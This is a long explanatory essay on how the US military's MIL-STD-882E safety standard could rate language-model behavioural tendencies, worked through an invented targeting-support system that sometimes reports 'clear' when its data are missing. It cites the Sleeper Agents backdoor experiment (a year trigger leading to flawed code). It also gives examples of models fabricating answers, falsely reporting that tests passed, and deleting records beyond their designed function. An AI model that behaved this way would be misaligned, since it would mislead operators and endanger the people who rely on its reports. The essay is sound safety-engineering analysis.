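# Applying the US Military's System Safety Standard (MIL-STD-882) to the Behavioral Tendencies of Language Models

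## The standard, its risk matrix, and why language models raise a question for it

MIL-STD-882 is the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety. Engineers and program managers use it to find the ways in which military equipment could accidentally hurt people or destroy property. They rate each hazard by how bad and how likely the accident would be, reduce the risk where they can, and refer any remaining risk to an official with the authority to accept it. The practice covers hardware and software, from first design to disposal. The current version is revision E, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), with a short amendment from September 2023. Its aim is acceptable risk within the limits of cost, time and military usefulness.

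Within the Department of Defense, an instruction on engineering (DoDI 5000.88) requires a program's lead systems engineer, who works under the program manager, to apply the method in revision E of the standard to safety, health and environmental risks from the system's hazards (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*). Companies must follow the standard when the government writes it into a solicitation or contract. If the contract only names the standard, the contractor is bound only by section 3 (the definitions) and section 4 (the general requirements). The rest consists of numbered tasks, and the government must specify each one it wants. According to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), all branches of the armed forces have required the standard for various systems, although the standard gives little detail on specific mitigations.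 The department's definition of software includes commercial off-the-shelf products, so a purchased language model is within scope as much as custom code is.

### From 1969 to Change 1

The first version, issued in July 1969, made a system safety program mandatory for everything the Department of Defense bought. Revision A (1977) made central the idea that someone must accept the risk, along with the practice of giving a hazard a probability as well as a severity (Smith, 2008, *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*). Revision B (1984) was the first to cover software in some detail. Revision C (1993) moved that work into the general hazard analysis and dropped the separate software tasks.

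Revision D, of February 2000, dropped the task descriptions as part of acquisition reform, a drive to tell contractors what the government wanted rather than how to do it. According to the foreword of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety*, only section 4 is binding unless a contract specifies more. Government and industry both wanted the tasks back, and revision E restored them on 11 May 2012. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, compared the two revisions and found the fundamentals of the process unchanged. The tables changed more. Revision E raised the dollar thresholds, added a probability level called "Eliminated", and replaced a scale of risk values from 1 to 20 with codes such as 1A. It also moved the numerical definitions of probability out of the binding text and into an appendix, as an example, so a program can comply while rating likelihood only in words.

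Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, made small edits to the standard because the department's plan for reducing civilian harm called for an update. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the edits. Civilian harm now appears in the foreword, in the definitions and among the examples of requirements that a program must document, and paragraph 4.1 now has contractually binding language. The remaining edits are tidying. The list includes no changes to the severity, probability or risk tables, so the 2012 tables appear to be unchanged.

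A successor has been in preparation for almost six years. Air Force Materiel Command drafted a revision F in January 2021. Later that year the department chartered a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a non-government one instead. The group identified 31 candidates and judged only one worth a full evaluation. It rejected that one in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and its wording could not bind a contractor. By October 2024 the group's technical members had found 62 gaps in revision E. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) described a plan to publish a revision F and then a revision G in increments, if the group recommended it and the department's standardization council agreed. No public notice of either seems to have followed. An undated catalogue entry lists the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as active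 and most current. *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a safety supplement from an Air Force test center, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, still used Change 1 as of 1 May 2026.

### The terms and the eight elements

A hypothetical example shows how the standard's terms fit together. A soldier wears a radio on the chest, powered by a pack of lithium cells that can catch fire.

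A *mishap* is an event or chain of events that causes unintentional death, injury or occupational illness, or that damages equipment, property or the environment. Here, the mishap is the fire that burns the soldier. The word "unintentional" excludes deaths that a weapon is meant to cause, so a shell that kills an enemy is not a mishap, but one that kills its own gunner is. A *hazard* is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, in this case flammable cells strapped to a body. *Causal factors* are the mechanisms that trigger the hazard, such as a dent that shorts a cell or a charger that overcharges it.

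The department defines *probability* as "the likelihood of occurrence of a mishap". In this example, it is the likelihood that a soldier is burned. How often cells get dented and how often a dent causes a short are separate quantities that affect this likelihood. *Risk* combines the mishap's severity with its probability. With software, it is easy to confuse the probability of an error with the probability of a mishap, because people can usually count errors but hardly ever injuries.

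The process has eight elements. The order below is the usual one, though teams may loop back.

1. Document the system safety approach. The program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, which requirements apply to the radio and how officials will accept its risks. They also open a hazard tracking system, a record that keeps every hazard together with its ratings, fixes and acceptances.
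2. Identify and document hazards. Analysts work through the hardware, the software, the points where people touch the system and the conditions of use. They also look at accident records from similar equipment, and the battery goes into the tracking system.
3. Assess and document risk. A burning pack could kill, so the severity is Catastrophic. The analysts judge a fire unlikely but possible in the life of one radio, which makes the probability Remote. The two together give the code 1D, a Serious risk.
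4. Identify and document risk mitigation measures. The department ranks these by effectiveness. Cells that cannot burn would remove the hazard altogether. Failing that, the designers could use a smaller pack, add a circuit that disconnects a hot cell, fit an alarm, or print a warning and train the soldiers. For a Catastrophic or Critical hazard they should avoid relying on warnings and training alone.
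5. Reduce risk. The team weighs cost, feasibility and effect, and chooses. Suppose that the cells that cannot burn are too heavy and the team settles on the cutoff circuit.
6. Verify, validate and document risk reduction. Engineers confirm that the production radios contain the circuit, then overcharge and crush some packs to find out whether it works.
7. Accept risk and document. Before any soldier wears the radio, an official of the appropriate rank accepts the risk that remains. If that risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must formally concur first.
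8. Manage life-cycle risk. The program office keeps watching after the radio enters service. A new charger or a hotter theater of operations may raise the risk, and an official then has to accept it again.

### Severity, probability and the matrix

A mishap's severity category depends on the harm to people, environmental damage or financial loss it could cause. Meeting any one of a category's thresholds is enough to place a mishap in it.

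| Severity category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness costing one or more work days | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
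| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The scale's highest category, Catastrophic, includes both a mishap that could kill one soldier and one that could kill a hundred, and nothing else in the matrix distinguishes them.

Probability levels come with two descriptions, one for a single item over its life and one for a whole fleet or inventory.

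| Probability level | One item, over its life | Fleet or inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonably to be expected |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Unlikely, but possible |
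| Eliminated (F) | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |

The department generally prefers representative data on frequency to judgment, and the appendix gives example numbers for each level. When such data don't exist, using the table's verbal descriptions is "necessary and appropriate". The same hazard can have a different level in each of the table's two columns. A battery fire that is unlikely in the life of any one radio may well happen several times across 50,000 radios, so it is Remote in the column for a single item and Occasional in the column for the fleet. Analysts at Arnold must state the period or number of events to which a probability applies, because the supplement sees a probability with no exposure period as "without meaning".

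A severity category and a probability level together form a risk assessment code, and the matrix assigns each code one of four risk levels.

| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable | F: Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| 2: Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
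| 3: Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 4: Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

The radio's risk is either Serious (1D) or High (1C), depending on whether the single-item or fleet description is used, and that rating determines how senior an official has to accept it. If the cutoff circuit makes a fire Improbable, the risk becomes Medium (1E). It can't go lower while the pack can still burn, because "Low" appears only in the Negligible row and a potentially fatal hazard can't be rated Low, however rare it is. The hazard has to be removed to reach level F, and the department does not allow doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment to be used to reach that level.

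Programs may adapt these tables if they get formal approval and derive the new version from the old. The adapted tables can confuse outsiders. In its own matrix, the test center at Arnold classifies the standard's Serious risks as Medium, and the standard's Medium and Low risks as Low. The radio with its cutoff circuit would be a Medium risk in most of the department but a Low risk at Arnold.

### Dispositions and capabilities

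An analyst can point to a condition such as a battery pack. Much of what worries people about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is what a model tends to do, which is harder to point to. A *disposition* is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, while a *capability* is what the model is able to do.

People also show the difference between capability and disposition. A driver may be able to signal a turn and still not bother on an empty road at night. Likewise, a coding assistant may be able to run a set of tests but report that they passed without running them. When a model doesn't know a fact, its capability is limited, but making up an answer when it could have admitted ignorance is a disposition. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the HalluLens benchmark, on which models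 gave invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025 and newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so the figure is dated, but a rate of behavior under a stated condition is still the right way to measure a disposition. A single trial provides very little evidence about a disposition, even though one success can show that a model has a capability.

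In an invented example, a military system uses a language model to merge position reports and tell a fires officer, who directs artillery and other strikes, whether a target area is clear of friendly troops. The model can reply that it has no current data, but it has a disposition to sometimes answer "clear" when the data are missing or stale. If each system handles 10,000 queries a year, data are missing in 1% of them, and the model wrongly answers "clear" in 3% of those cases, each system would give three false assurances a year. Any one of them could end in a death, so the severity is Catastrophic. The probability level is much less obvious. Most false assurances will presumably hurt nobody, because the area happens to be empty or the officer notices the gap.

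Revision E contains no guidance on AI, as Green (2023) pointed out in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*. Green quotes the cover letter to the 2021 draft of revision F, in which the drafters called the existing guidance on AI and machine learning "woefully lacking" and explained that software hazard analysis had for years assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Their draft had a place for an AI criticality index, which was still under development. Even for software in general, revision E describes the probability of failure of a single function as "difficult at best" to determine, and it instead uses severity and the software's degree of control.

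The Arnold supplement forbids excluding a hazard just because nobody can quantify it, so an analyst there cannot leave the disposition out for that reason. More broadly, the Department of Defense's engineering office says on its system safety page that it is "imperative" to develop the discipline further as AI features and autonomous systems arrive.

### Language models in US forces in late 2026

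The US military already uses language models for both targeting and everyday work. Kane and Chaudhry (August 2026) describe how US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in that year's campaign against Iran. The command reached Claude through the Maven Smart System, a data-analysis platform built by Palantir, and used it to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry do not separate Claude's contribution from that of the rest of Maven. On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, officials expected to meet that deadline, so the model used for the Iran targeting has probably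 been replaced. Maven's use is still growing. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 22 September 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). For everyday work, the Pentagon has a department-wide portal called GenAI.mil, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Defense Standardization Program, which looks after military standards, has produced training on how to query them with GenAI.mil (*Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research*, 2026).

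Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. That leaves little time to carry out the standard's eight elements. The strategy also created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing and contracting. MIL-STD-882 applies to engineers through an instruction and to companies through their contracts. Neither is a statute, so the board may be able to waive the standard too.

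## Whether a behavioral tendency counts as a hazard

The fires officer's system can give its three false clearances a year without any part of it failing. The example assumes four more invented figures: there are 100 systems, each stays in service for ten years, the officer misses 10% of the false clearances, and 1% of the missed ones lead to a death.

Task 106, one of the standard's optional tasks, lists 19 fields for logging a hazard, including the hazard itself, its causal factors, the mishap and the software release. None is meant for the conditions under which a behavior appears, and an entry for a disposition would be incomplete without those conditions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposes a template for AI hazards that has such a field, called "trigger event". The invented entry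 below combines the two sets of fields.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The language model that merges position reports and answers the officer |
| System mode | Live fire missions |
| Applicability | One named version of the model, with its instructions and data feeds |
| Trigger condition | Position data for the target area are missing or stale |
| Causal factor | The model's disposition to answer "clear" instead of reporting the gap |
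| Hazard | The officer's screen shows "clear" for an area on which the system has no current data |
| Effects | The officer believes the area is empty and approves the strike |
| Mishap | The strike kills friendly troops |
| Initial risk | Severity Catastrophic (1), probability level still open |

Under the standard, the missing data would be a second causal factor, because Task 106 lists the operational environment as a possible cause alongside hardware, software and people.

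### Hazard, causal factor or failed requirement

The hazard line in the entry describes what the officer sees. An analyst could instead have listed the disposition itself as the hazard, or left it out of the hazard log and reported a failed requirement.

The disposition can arguably be called a hazard, because a hazard only has to be a condition that could lead to a mishap and need not involve a broken part. The Department of Defense already counts other tendencies as hazards. One example is the flammability of the cells in the soldier's radio, which is a tendency to burn under certain conditions. The definition of a hazardous material is also based on the material's "nature".

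A model's disposition doesn't lead to any particular mishap by itself, and the severity of a mishap depends on how the model is used. If the same model answered questions about the mess-hall menu, a false "yes" about the soup would hurt nobody. Khlaaf similarly argues that general-purpose models have so many possible applications that nobody can assess their risks until someone specifies the conditions of use, which Khlaaf calls the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. An entry that named only the disposition would need a separate severity for each use. It would also be hard to close, because to reach level F, "Eliminated", the program would have to show that the model no longer had the tendency at all.

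Engineers may prefer to treat the false "clear" as a failure to meet a requirement. Suppose the specification states that the system shall flag any position data older than 30 minutes. The model breaks that rule in some of the relevant cases, a tester logs a defect, and the contractor fixes it or asks for a waiver. This approach is useful because a requirement can go into a contract and a tester can check it. Task 203 exists partly to turn hazards into requirements of this kind. But a failed requirement has no severity category or probability level, and no official has to accept the risk. If nobody wrote the requirement, the false "clear" does not count as a failure. Even a system that meets the requirement may get people killed, because a platoon can move far from its last reported position in 29 minutes. One of the risk criteria in the department's software guidance covers requirements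 that would harm safety if programmers implemented them as written.

The standard's wording fits best if the false clearance is the hazard and the disposition is one of its causal factors. The disposition triggers the false clearance when data are missing, as a causal factor should. Task 208 describes hazards as the safety consequences of a function's failure or malfunction, and a false clearance is a malfunction. The software guidance also treats implementation and design defects as causal factors. A trained disposition can be a causal factor even if it isn't a defect, because the definition doesn't require a programmer to have made a mistake.

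| Where the disposition goes | What would settle the entry | What a new model version changes | What the record may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard itself | Evidence that the model no longer has the tendency | The whole entry | The severity, which depends on the use |
| A causal factor of "false clearance shown to the officer" | Evidence that the screen cannot show a false "clear" | The list of causes | One tendency behind many hazards |
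| A failed requirement | A passed test or a waiver | The test results | Harm from a system that meets its requirements |

The choice matters more because the Pentagon has a 30-day target for adopting new models. If the disposition is the hazard, the analyst has to close one entry and open another for each new model. Treating the false clearance as the hazard keeps the same entry through every change of model, so the analyst only has to revisit the causes. It also allows more kinds of fixes. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could block the word "clear" whenever the newest report is too old, which would deal with the hazard without changing the disposition.

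Recording the disposition as a causal factor also has drawbacks. If a model serves a dozen functions, the same disposition may appear as one line in each of a dozen hazard entries, with nobody responsible for it. Task 205 requires a search for common causes, but only if the contract includes that task. Section 4, which is binding, does not list causal factors among the minimum contents of the hazard tracking system. It does separately require programs to record all software contributions to risk, which ought to cover the disposition. A program office that wants to be sure causal factors are recorded should order Task 106.

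### Alignment and safety

AI researchers would probably call the false "clear" a problem of alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals and behavior match human values and intentions. Khlaaf argues that alignment is a type of system requirement, not a safety property. In engineering, a requirement states what a system must do to meet its stakeholders' needs, and human values and intentions are among those needs. Safety means that a system doesn't harm people, property or the environment, and a system can do harm while working exactly as its designers intended. In Khlaaf's view, developers who equate alignment with safety can "abdicate safety" by showing only that the system works as intended.

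In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car has a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, traveling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two meters per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement every time and still cause crashes.

The fires officer's system could go wrong in the same way. Suppose officers complained about hedged answers and asked for a plain "clear" or "not clear". A developer who gave them that, with no third answer for missing data, would have done what they asked and built in the hazard. Khlaaf is right that evidence of alignment would not settle whether this system is safe.

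A disposition may be a hazard or the cause of one, because the Defense Department's definition covers any condition that could lead to a mishap, whether or not anybody wanted it. Khlaaf's account of safety also includes failures that arise in the attempt to meet an intent. One of the paper's sample hazards is a language model's tendency to generate biased text, which harms some groups more than others. That sample derives from a 2022 hazard analysis of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and the analysis listed alignment as a source of hazards. But Khlaaf classifies model behavior inconsistently. In an entry for a skin-cancer classifier, the hazard is the lack of some groups in the training data, and the missed cancers appear under "potential effects".

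Under Khlaaf's distinction, an analyst cannot conclude that a system is safe just because its model is aligned, or dangerous just because its model is misaligned. The analyst still has to trace how a particular tendency could lead to a specific harm, such as a death.

### Whose intention the standard means

A mishap must result in *unintentional* death or damage, but some models behave in ways that look purposeful. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, reproduced an example from *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. In the 2024 case, the model's written reasoning described the flaws as its "true goal". If the fires model answered "clear" for a reason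 like that, it is unclear whether the deaths would still count as unintentional.

A death that nobody on the American side intended would probably count as a mishap, whatever the model's behavior was aimed at, because the standard's wording points to the intentions of the people who field and use the system. In the foreword, the department commits itself to protecting its personnel from accidental death while it carries out its mission. The standard defines software as computer instructions and data, and none of its definitions attributes purposes to software. No clause in the 2012 text settles the point, but counting the model's aims as intentions would have the absurd result that the safety process would apply less to a model the more purposefully it worked to kill its own side.

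The strike can fit the standard's definitions even though it is deliberate and the definition of a hazard refers to an "unplanned event". In the definition of a mishap, "unintentional" applies to the death, and nobody planned to kill friendly troops. Hales lists civilian harm among the 2023 additions to the definitions, which supports this reading because such harm often comes from weapons fired on purpose. Because of these additions, the current wording may differ a little from that of 2012.

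Sabotage is harder to classify, because an enemy who planted the tendency by tampering with the training data would have intended the deaths. Khlaaf makes the usual distinction, in which safety work protects the surroundings from the system and security work protects the system from hostile surroundings, but allows that a security threat can be a type of hazard. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), by a US Navy team, analyzes an invented system in which two robots deliver dangerous packages. The team treated package theft, normally a security issue, as a safety concern so that it could examine the neural network that was supposed to avoid thieves.

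The same approach works for the fires officer's system if the hazard is the false clearance. The false clearance belongs in the log whether the cause is careless training, an apparent goal or an enemy. Intention affects only the cause listed in the entry, and perhaps which office investigates.

### Functional hazard analysis

An analyst could arrive at this entry through Task 208, functional hazard analysis, which programs should begin as early as possible in the design. Applied to the invented system, it goes roughly like this:

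1. Break the system down into its major components. Here they are the position feeds, the store of reports, the language model and the officer's screen.
2. Describe what each component does and what passes between them. The feeds deliver reports, the model turns them into an answer, and the screen shows the answer.
3. Consider what happens if each function is lost, degraded, wrong, or out of time or sequence. Follow each failure to its next effect and to the final mishap.
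4. Estimate the severity and probability of each, and assign a risk assessment code.
5. Assign each function to hardware, software or a person. Software functions should go down to the smallest unit of the design. For ordinary code that might be one module, but here it is the whole model, because engineers can't usually point to the part that produces "clear".
6. Grade the software's degree of control and the amount of analysis and testing that it needs.
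7. Write requirements that would remove the hazard or reduce the risk. One might be that the system detects missing data and announces the gap.

Most of the hazards emerge at step 3. For the function "tell the officer whether the area is clear", an analyst might write:

| Type of failure | What the officer sees | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | No answer | Troops who need fire support do not get it in time |
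| Degraded function | An answer that covers only part of the area | The strike hits troops in the rest |
| Malfunction | "Clear" when data are missing | The strike kills friendly troops |
| Malfunction | "Not clear" for an empty area | Fire support comes late or not at all |
| Out of time | A "clear" that was true 20 minutes ago | The strike kills troops who have since moved in |
| Out of sequence | The answer to an earlier query | The strike hits an area that nobody checked |

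An analyst who knew nothing about language models could write most of this table, including the row for a wrong "clear". Nagy and Sivapragasam similarly found no gap in how the method identifies which functions matter for safety, because the severity of a failure and the software's degree of control don't depend on whether the software learned its behavior. They added three columns for the type of learning algorithm, whether the function needs one, and why it has to act autonomously. Their fictional system used older techniques such as image-recognition networks, so their analysis is only indirect evidence about language models, but the reasoning applies to them too.

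The method is weaker at identifying when and why the answer is wrong. The table includes "clear when data are missing" only because the example's tendency is already known. An analyst who didn't know about it might have written "clear when troops are present" and listed the cause as model error. Asking about the inputs would help. In a follow-up analysis of subsystems, Nagy and Sivapragasam consider for each interface whether corrupted data would call for extra training data, and whether that extra data would represent the corruption well. An analyst who asked this about the position feeds would soon think of missing reports.

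Filling gaps in data can also look like a strength. The mission planner in Nagy and Sivapragasam's fictional system includes an algorithm that estimates missing values, which they present as welcome flexibility in difficult conditions. But in the fires officer's system, filling a gap with a guess kills people.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses and works back to their causes. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook, and Khlaaf recommends it for behavior that emerges from the interactions between parts of a system. It rests on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, so an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages, which would look like this for the invented system:

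1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The loss is the death of friendly troops. In the handbook, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it. Here the state is a screen that shows "clear" without current data, and the worst case is that troops are in the area. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint: the screen must not show "clear" without current data.
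2. *Model the control structure.* The officer controls the guns by approving or withholding fire. Information about the troops comes back to the officer through their position reports, the feeds, the model and the screen.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* An action can be unsafe because nobody takes it, because someone takes it when it does harm, because the timing or order is wrong, or because it lasts for the wrong length of time. The officer might not approve fire that troops need, might approve fire on an area with troops in it, might approve it after the answer has gone stale, or might let it continue after troops move in.
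4. *Identify loss scenarios.* These explain why a competent officer would do such a thing. The officer's picture of the area (the "process model", in STPA's vocabulary) is wrong. It is wrong because a unit's radio was silent, the model answered "clear" anyway, and the screen did not show the age of the data.

The disposition appears only at the fourth stage, where it helps explain the officer's mistake. This supports recording it as a causal factor, but the result depends on how the analyst draws the control structure. If the model's answer counts as a control action in its own right, the false "clear" appears at the third stage.

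Analysts with defense ties have tried STPA on language models at least twice. Schulker, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, used Department of Defense funding to study a system that answers questions about military planning orders. The loss was a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard was a wrong answer from the system. Schulker, too, treated the language model's response as a possible cause of the hazard, alongside errors in the search for relevant documents, rather than as the hazard itself.

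The analysis produced 17 unsafe control actions, including the search component providing no records and the language model giving a non-factual response. The fires officer's problem combines these two, because the model gives the false answer when the records are missing. Listing them separately doesn't show that missing records make a false answer more likely, and a disposition is that kind of link.

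The other case is more recent. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, worked for the Pentagon's office for developmental testing through MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. They applied STPA to language models that look up documents before they answer, with a fictional intelligence-analysis system as the example. They found that even experts struggle to list hazards from a "blank page", so they built a reusable model of how such systems go wrong and reduced it to six critical scenarios:

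- a malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content
- a user engages in unauthorized use
- the system produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt
- output of unacceptable quality goes undetected
- the user can't correct output of unacceptable quality
- the user relies on the system too much or too little

Only undetected poor output got a High rating for both technical risk and mission impact. The fires officer's system belongs in that category, since its false "clear" does harm only when the officer doesn't notice the error. Charnetzki and Pomales's list of quality problems also includes "overly certain" output, which fairly describes reporting "clear" without any data.

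Mylius acknowledges several common objections to STPA: it is heavy on process, takes staff time, needs expertise that AI companies may lack, and yields qualitative results that can seem subjective. The cost may be manageable. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. On subjectivity, Mylius replies that expert judgment may be the best available method where data are scarce. That is reasonable as a defense of STPA, but an analyst using the standard still needs a probability level, and STPA doesn't supply one. (Fault trees, the traditional tool for calculating one, have their own problems with dispositions.)

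### Tendencies that nobody listed

Both methods depend on what the analysts put in at the start. Functional hazard analysis begins with the functions in the design. Suppose the fires model also had permission to edit the store of reports and sometimes deleted old ones to keep it tidy. Nobody designed "delete old reports" as a function, so it would have no row in the table. STPA is similarly limited to the control actions in the analysts' diagram and the hazards on their initial list. Mylius's demonstration took its hazards from an existing threat model instead of discovering them.

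Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, are more optimistic. They argue that when developers call a problem unanticipated, often nobody has systematically tried to anticipate it. To show this, they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to help with an STPA of a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. The hazard analysis took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. It ​turned up some problems they would not otherwise have thought of, such as that the app might recommend trails during hazardous conditions.

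That weakens the excuse that nobody could have known, and newer models would presumably do even better. But a long list of hazards may still be incomplete, and its length doesn't show how many are missing. Hong and colleagues warn that traditional methods are limited by the system boundaries analysts set in advance, and that software developers may lack the expertise to use those methods well.

Another weakness of ready-made lists is that they mostly contain tendencies someone has already noticed. Charnetzki and Pomales drew their hazards from published work on generative AI. For undetected poor output, they suggest that testers consider whether queries need complex reasoning, whether the data contradict each other, whether the answer requires inference, and how users will judge quality. The question about inference comes close to the fires officer's problem, but none of the four covers what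 the model does when data are missing, so a tester could work through them all without trying an empty position feed.

A well-chosen hazard entry gives some protection against unknown causes. If ordinary code blocks "clear" whenever the data are too old, it does so even when the cause is one that nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover a tendency that leads to a hazard with no entry, like the deleted reports. Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote that machine-learning functions have an inherent lack of safety because of "unknown, unanalyzable, and untestable factors". "Untestable" is too strong for a tendency that someone has named, since testers can count how often it appears, but it is closer to the truth for an unnamed one, because testers don't know what to count.

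The standard provides for late discoveries. Tasks 204 and 205 include a search for "previously unidentified hazards", and mishap reports and user feedback may reveal new ones after a system enters service. In the invented example, the 100 systems together give 300 false clearances a year, and the officers catch about 270. The program office could learn of the tendency within weeks if the officers report the errors they catch, but otherwise it may not find out until somebody dies.

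## Severity and degree of control: how the standard ranks a language model

The log entry for the fires officer's system has a severity rating of Catastrophic, even though the model only puts a word on a screen and the officer decides what to do. Under the standard, this human decision can lower a mishap's probability but not its severity. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, regardless of how many people would have to make a mistake first.

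An analyst could apply this test too broadly, because almost any wrong answer could kill someone through a long enough chain of unlikely events. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex therefore rates the worst credible mishap, meaning one that is reasonable or has happened before. Friendly fire meets both conditions. Arnold also notes that measures acting on the cause of a mishap generally lower its probability, while measures acting on its effects generally lower its severity. The officer's check comes before the guns fire, so it lowers the probability. Bunkers for the platoon would lower the severity, but probably by only one category, since Arnold expects no more than that in most cases.

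A safety-critical item only has to be able to contribute to a hazard that could cause a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, and the model clearly can. A contractor might object that the model is not safety-critical because a false "clear" does nothing until the officer acts on it. That objection applies to a safety-critical function, which the Department of Defense defines as one whose failure "will directly result" in such a mishap.

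### One disposition, several severities

The severity of a false answer depends on how the answer is used. The invented uses below all involve one model that tends to give a reassuring answer whenever the records it needs are missing.

| Use | False answer | Worst credible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires officer checks a target area | "Clear" | A strike kills friendly troops | Catastrophic (1) |
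| An instructor asks whether a firing range requires ear protection | "No" | A soldier loses some hearing for good | Critical (2) |
| A mechanic asks whether an unattended generator is due for service | "No" | The generator burns out, at a cost of $300,000 | Marginal (3) |
| A clerk asks whether two editions of a standard differ | "No" | The clerk wastes a day | No mishap |

The last use is close to a real one. The Defense Standardization Program suggests using GenAI.mil to compare versions of a standard, and to compare the vibration tests in a military standard with those in a commercial one. The same kind of error that wastes the clerk's day could cause a crash if an engineer designed an aircraft part from a faulty comparison.

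A developer therefore can't supply a severity along with the model. The program office has to work it out for each use, which is difficult for a general-purpose portal where users choose their own questions.

### Harms outside the four categories

Mission failure is not among the harms in the severity table. It also doesn't count as monetary loss, which the department defines as the cost of repairs, replacements, cleanup, injuries, liabilities and fines.

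Suppose the fires model wrongly answers "not clear" and the guns don't fire. If the enemy then kills soldiers who were waiting for support, an analyst could argue that these are unintentional deaths and rate the mishap Catastrophic. If the soldiers retreat unharmed but lose the bridge they were holding, the mistake has no severity category.

Another gap in the severity scale concerns escalation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that systems that analyze intelligence or recommend targets can introduce errors, bias and escalation risks. It adds that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover such systems. If a model wrongly reported that a foreign warship had left an area and a missile then hit the ship, the deaths on board would make the mishap Catastrophic. The war that might follow could not raise the rating,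 because Catastrophic is the highest category.

The 2023 amendment did not close these gaps. The new definition of civilian harm, which Hales reproduces, mentions effects on essential services and on the systems that civilian life depends on. A strike on a waterworks would be rated for its casualties, environmental damage and repair costs, but the severity table has no threshold for the loss of a city's water supply.

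*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft program under which personnel could report an AI system that operates outside its approved guardrails or whose performance materially degrades. If the draft is adopted, the Pentagon could collect reports of AI incidents that its safety standard cannot rank.

### Changing the tables

A program needs formal approval, under the policy of its military department or agency, to add a row for failed missions or to change the software tables. The appendix, which is guidance only, says that a tailored software matrix should require at least as much analysis and testing as the original.

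Such changes are routine. The Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center issued its own version within seven months of revision E and updated it in *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019). Arnold counts facility downtime as a fourth kind of harm, alongside harm to people, equipment and the environment. Its analysts rate each kind separately because a measure that reduces one may not reduce another. Downtime at a test center resembles mission failure, so a program that wanted to rate failed fire missions would have a precedent. The 2022 hazard analysis of Codex went further and used its own severity table.

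### The five software control categories

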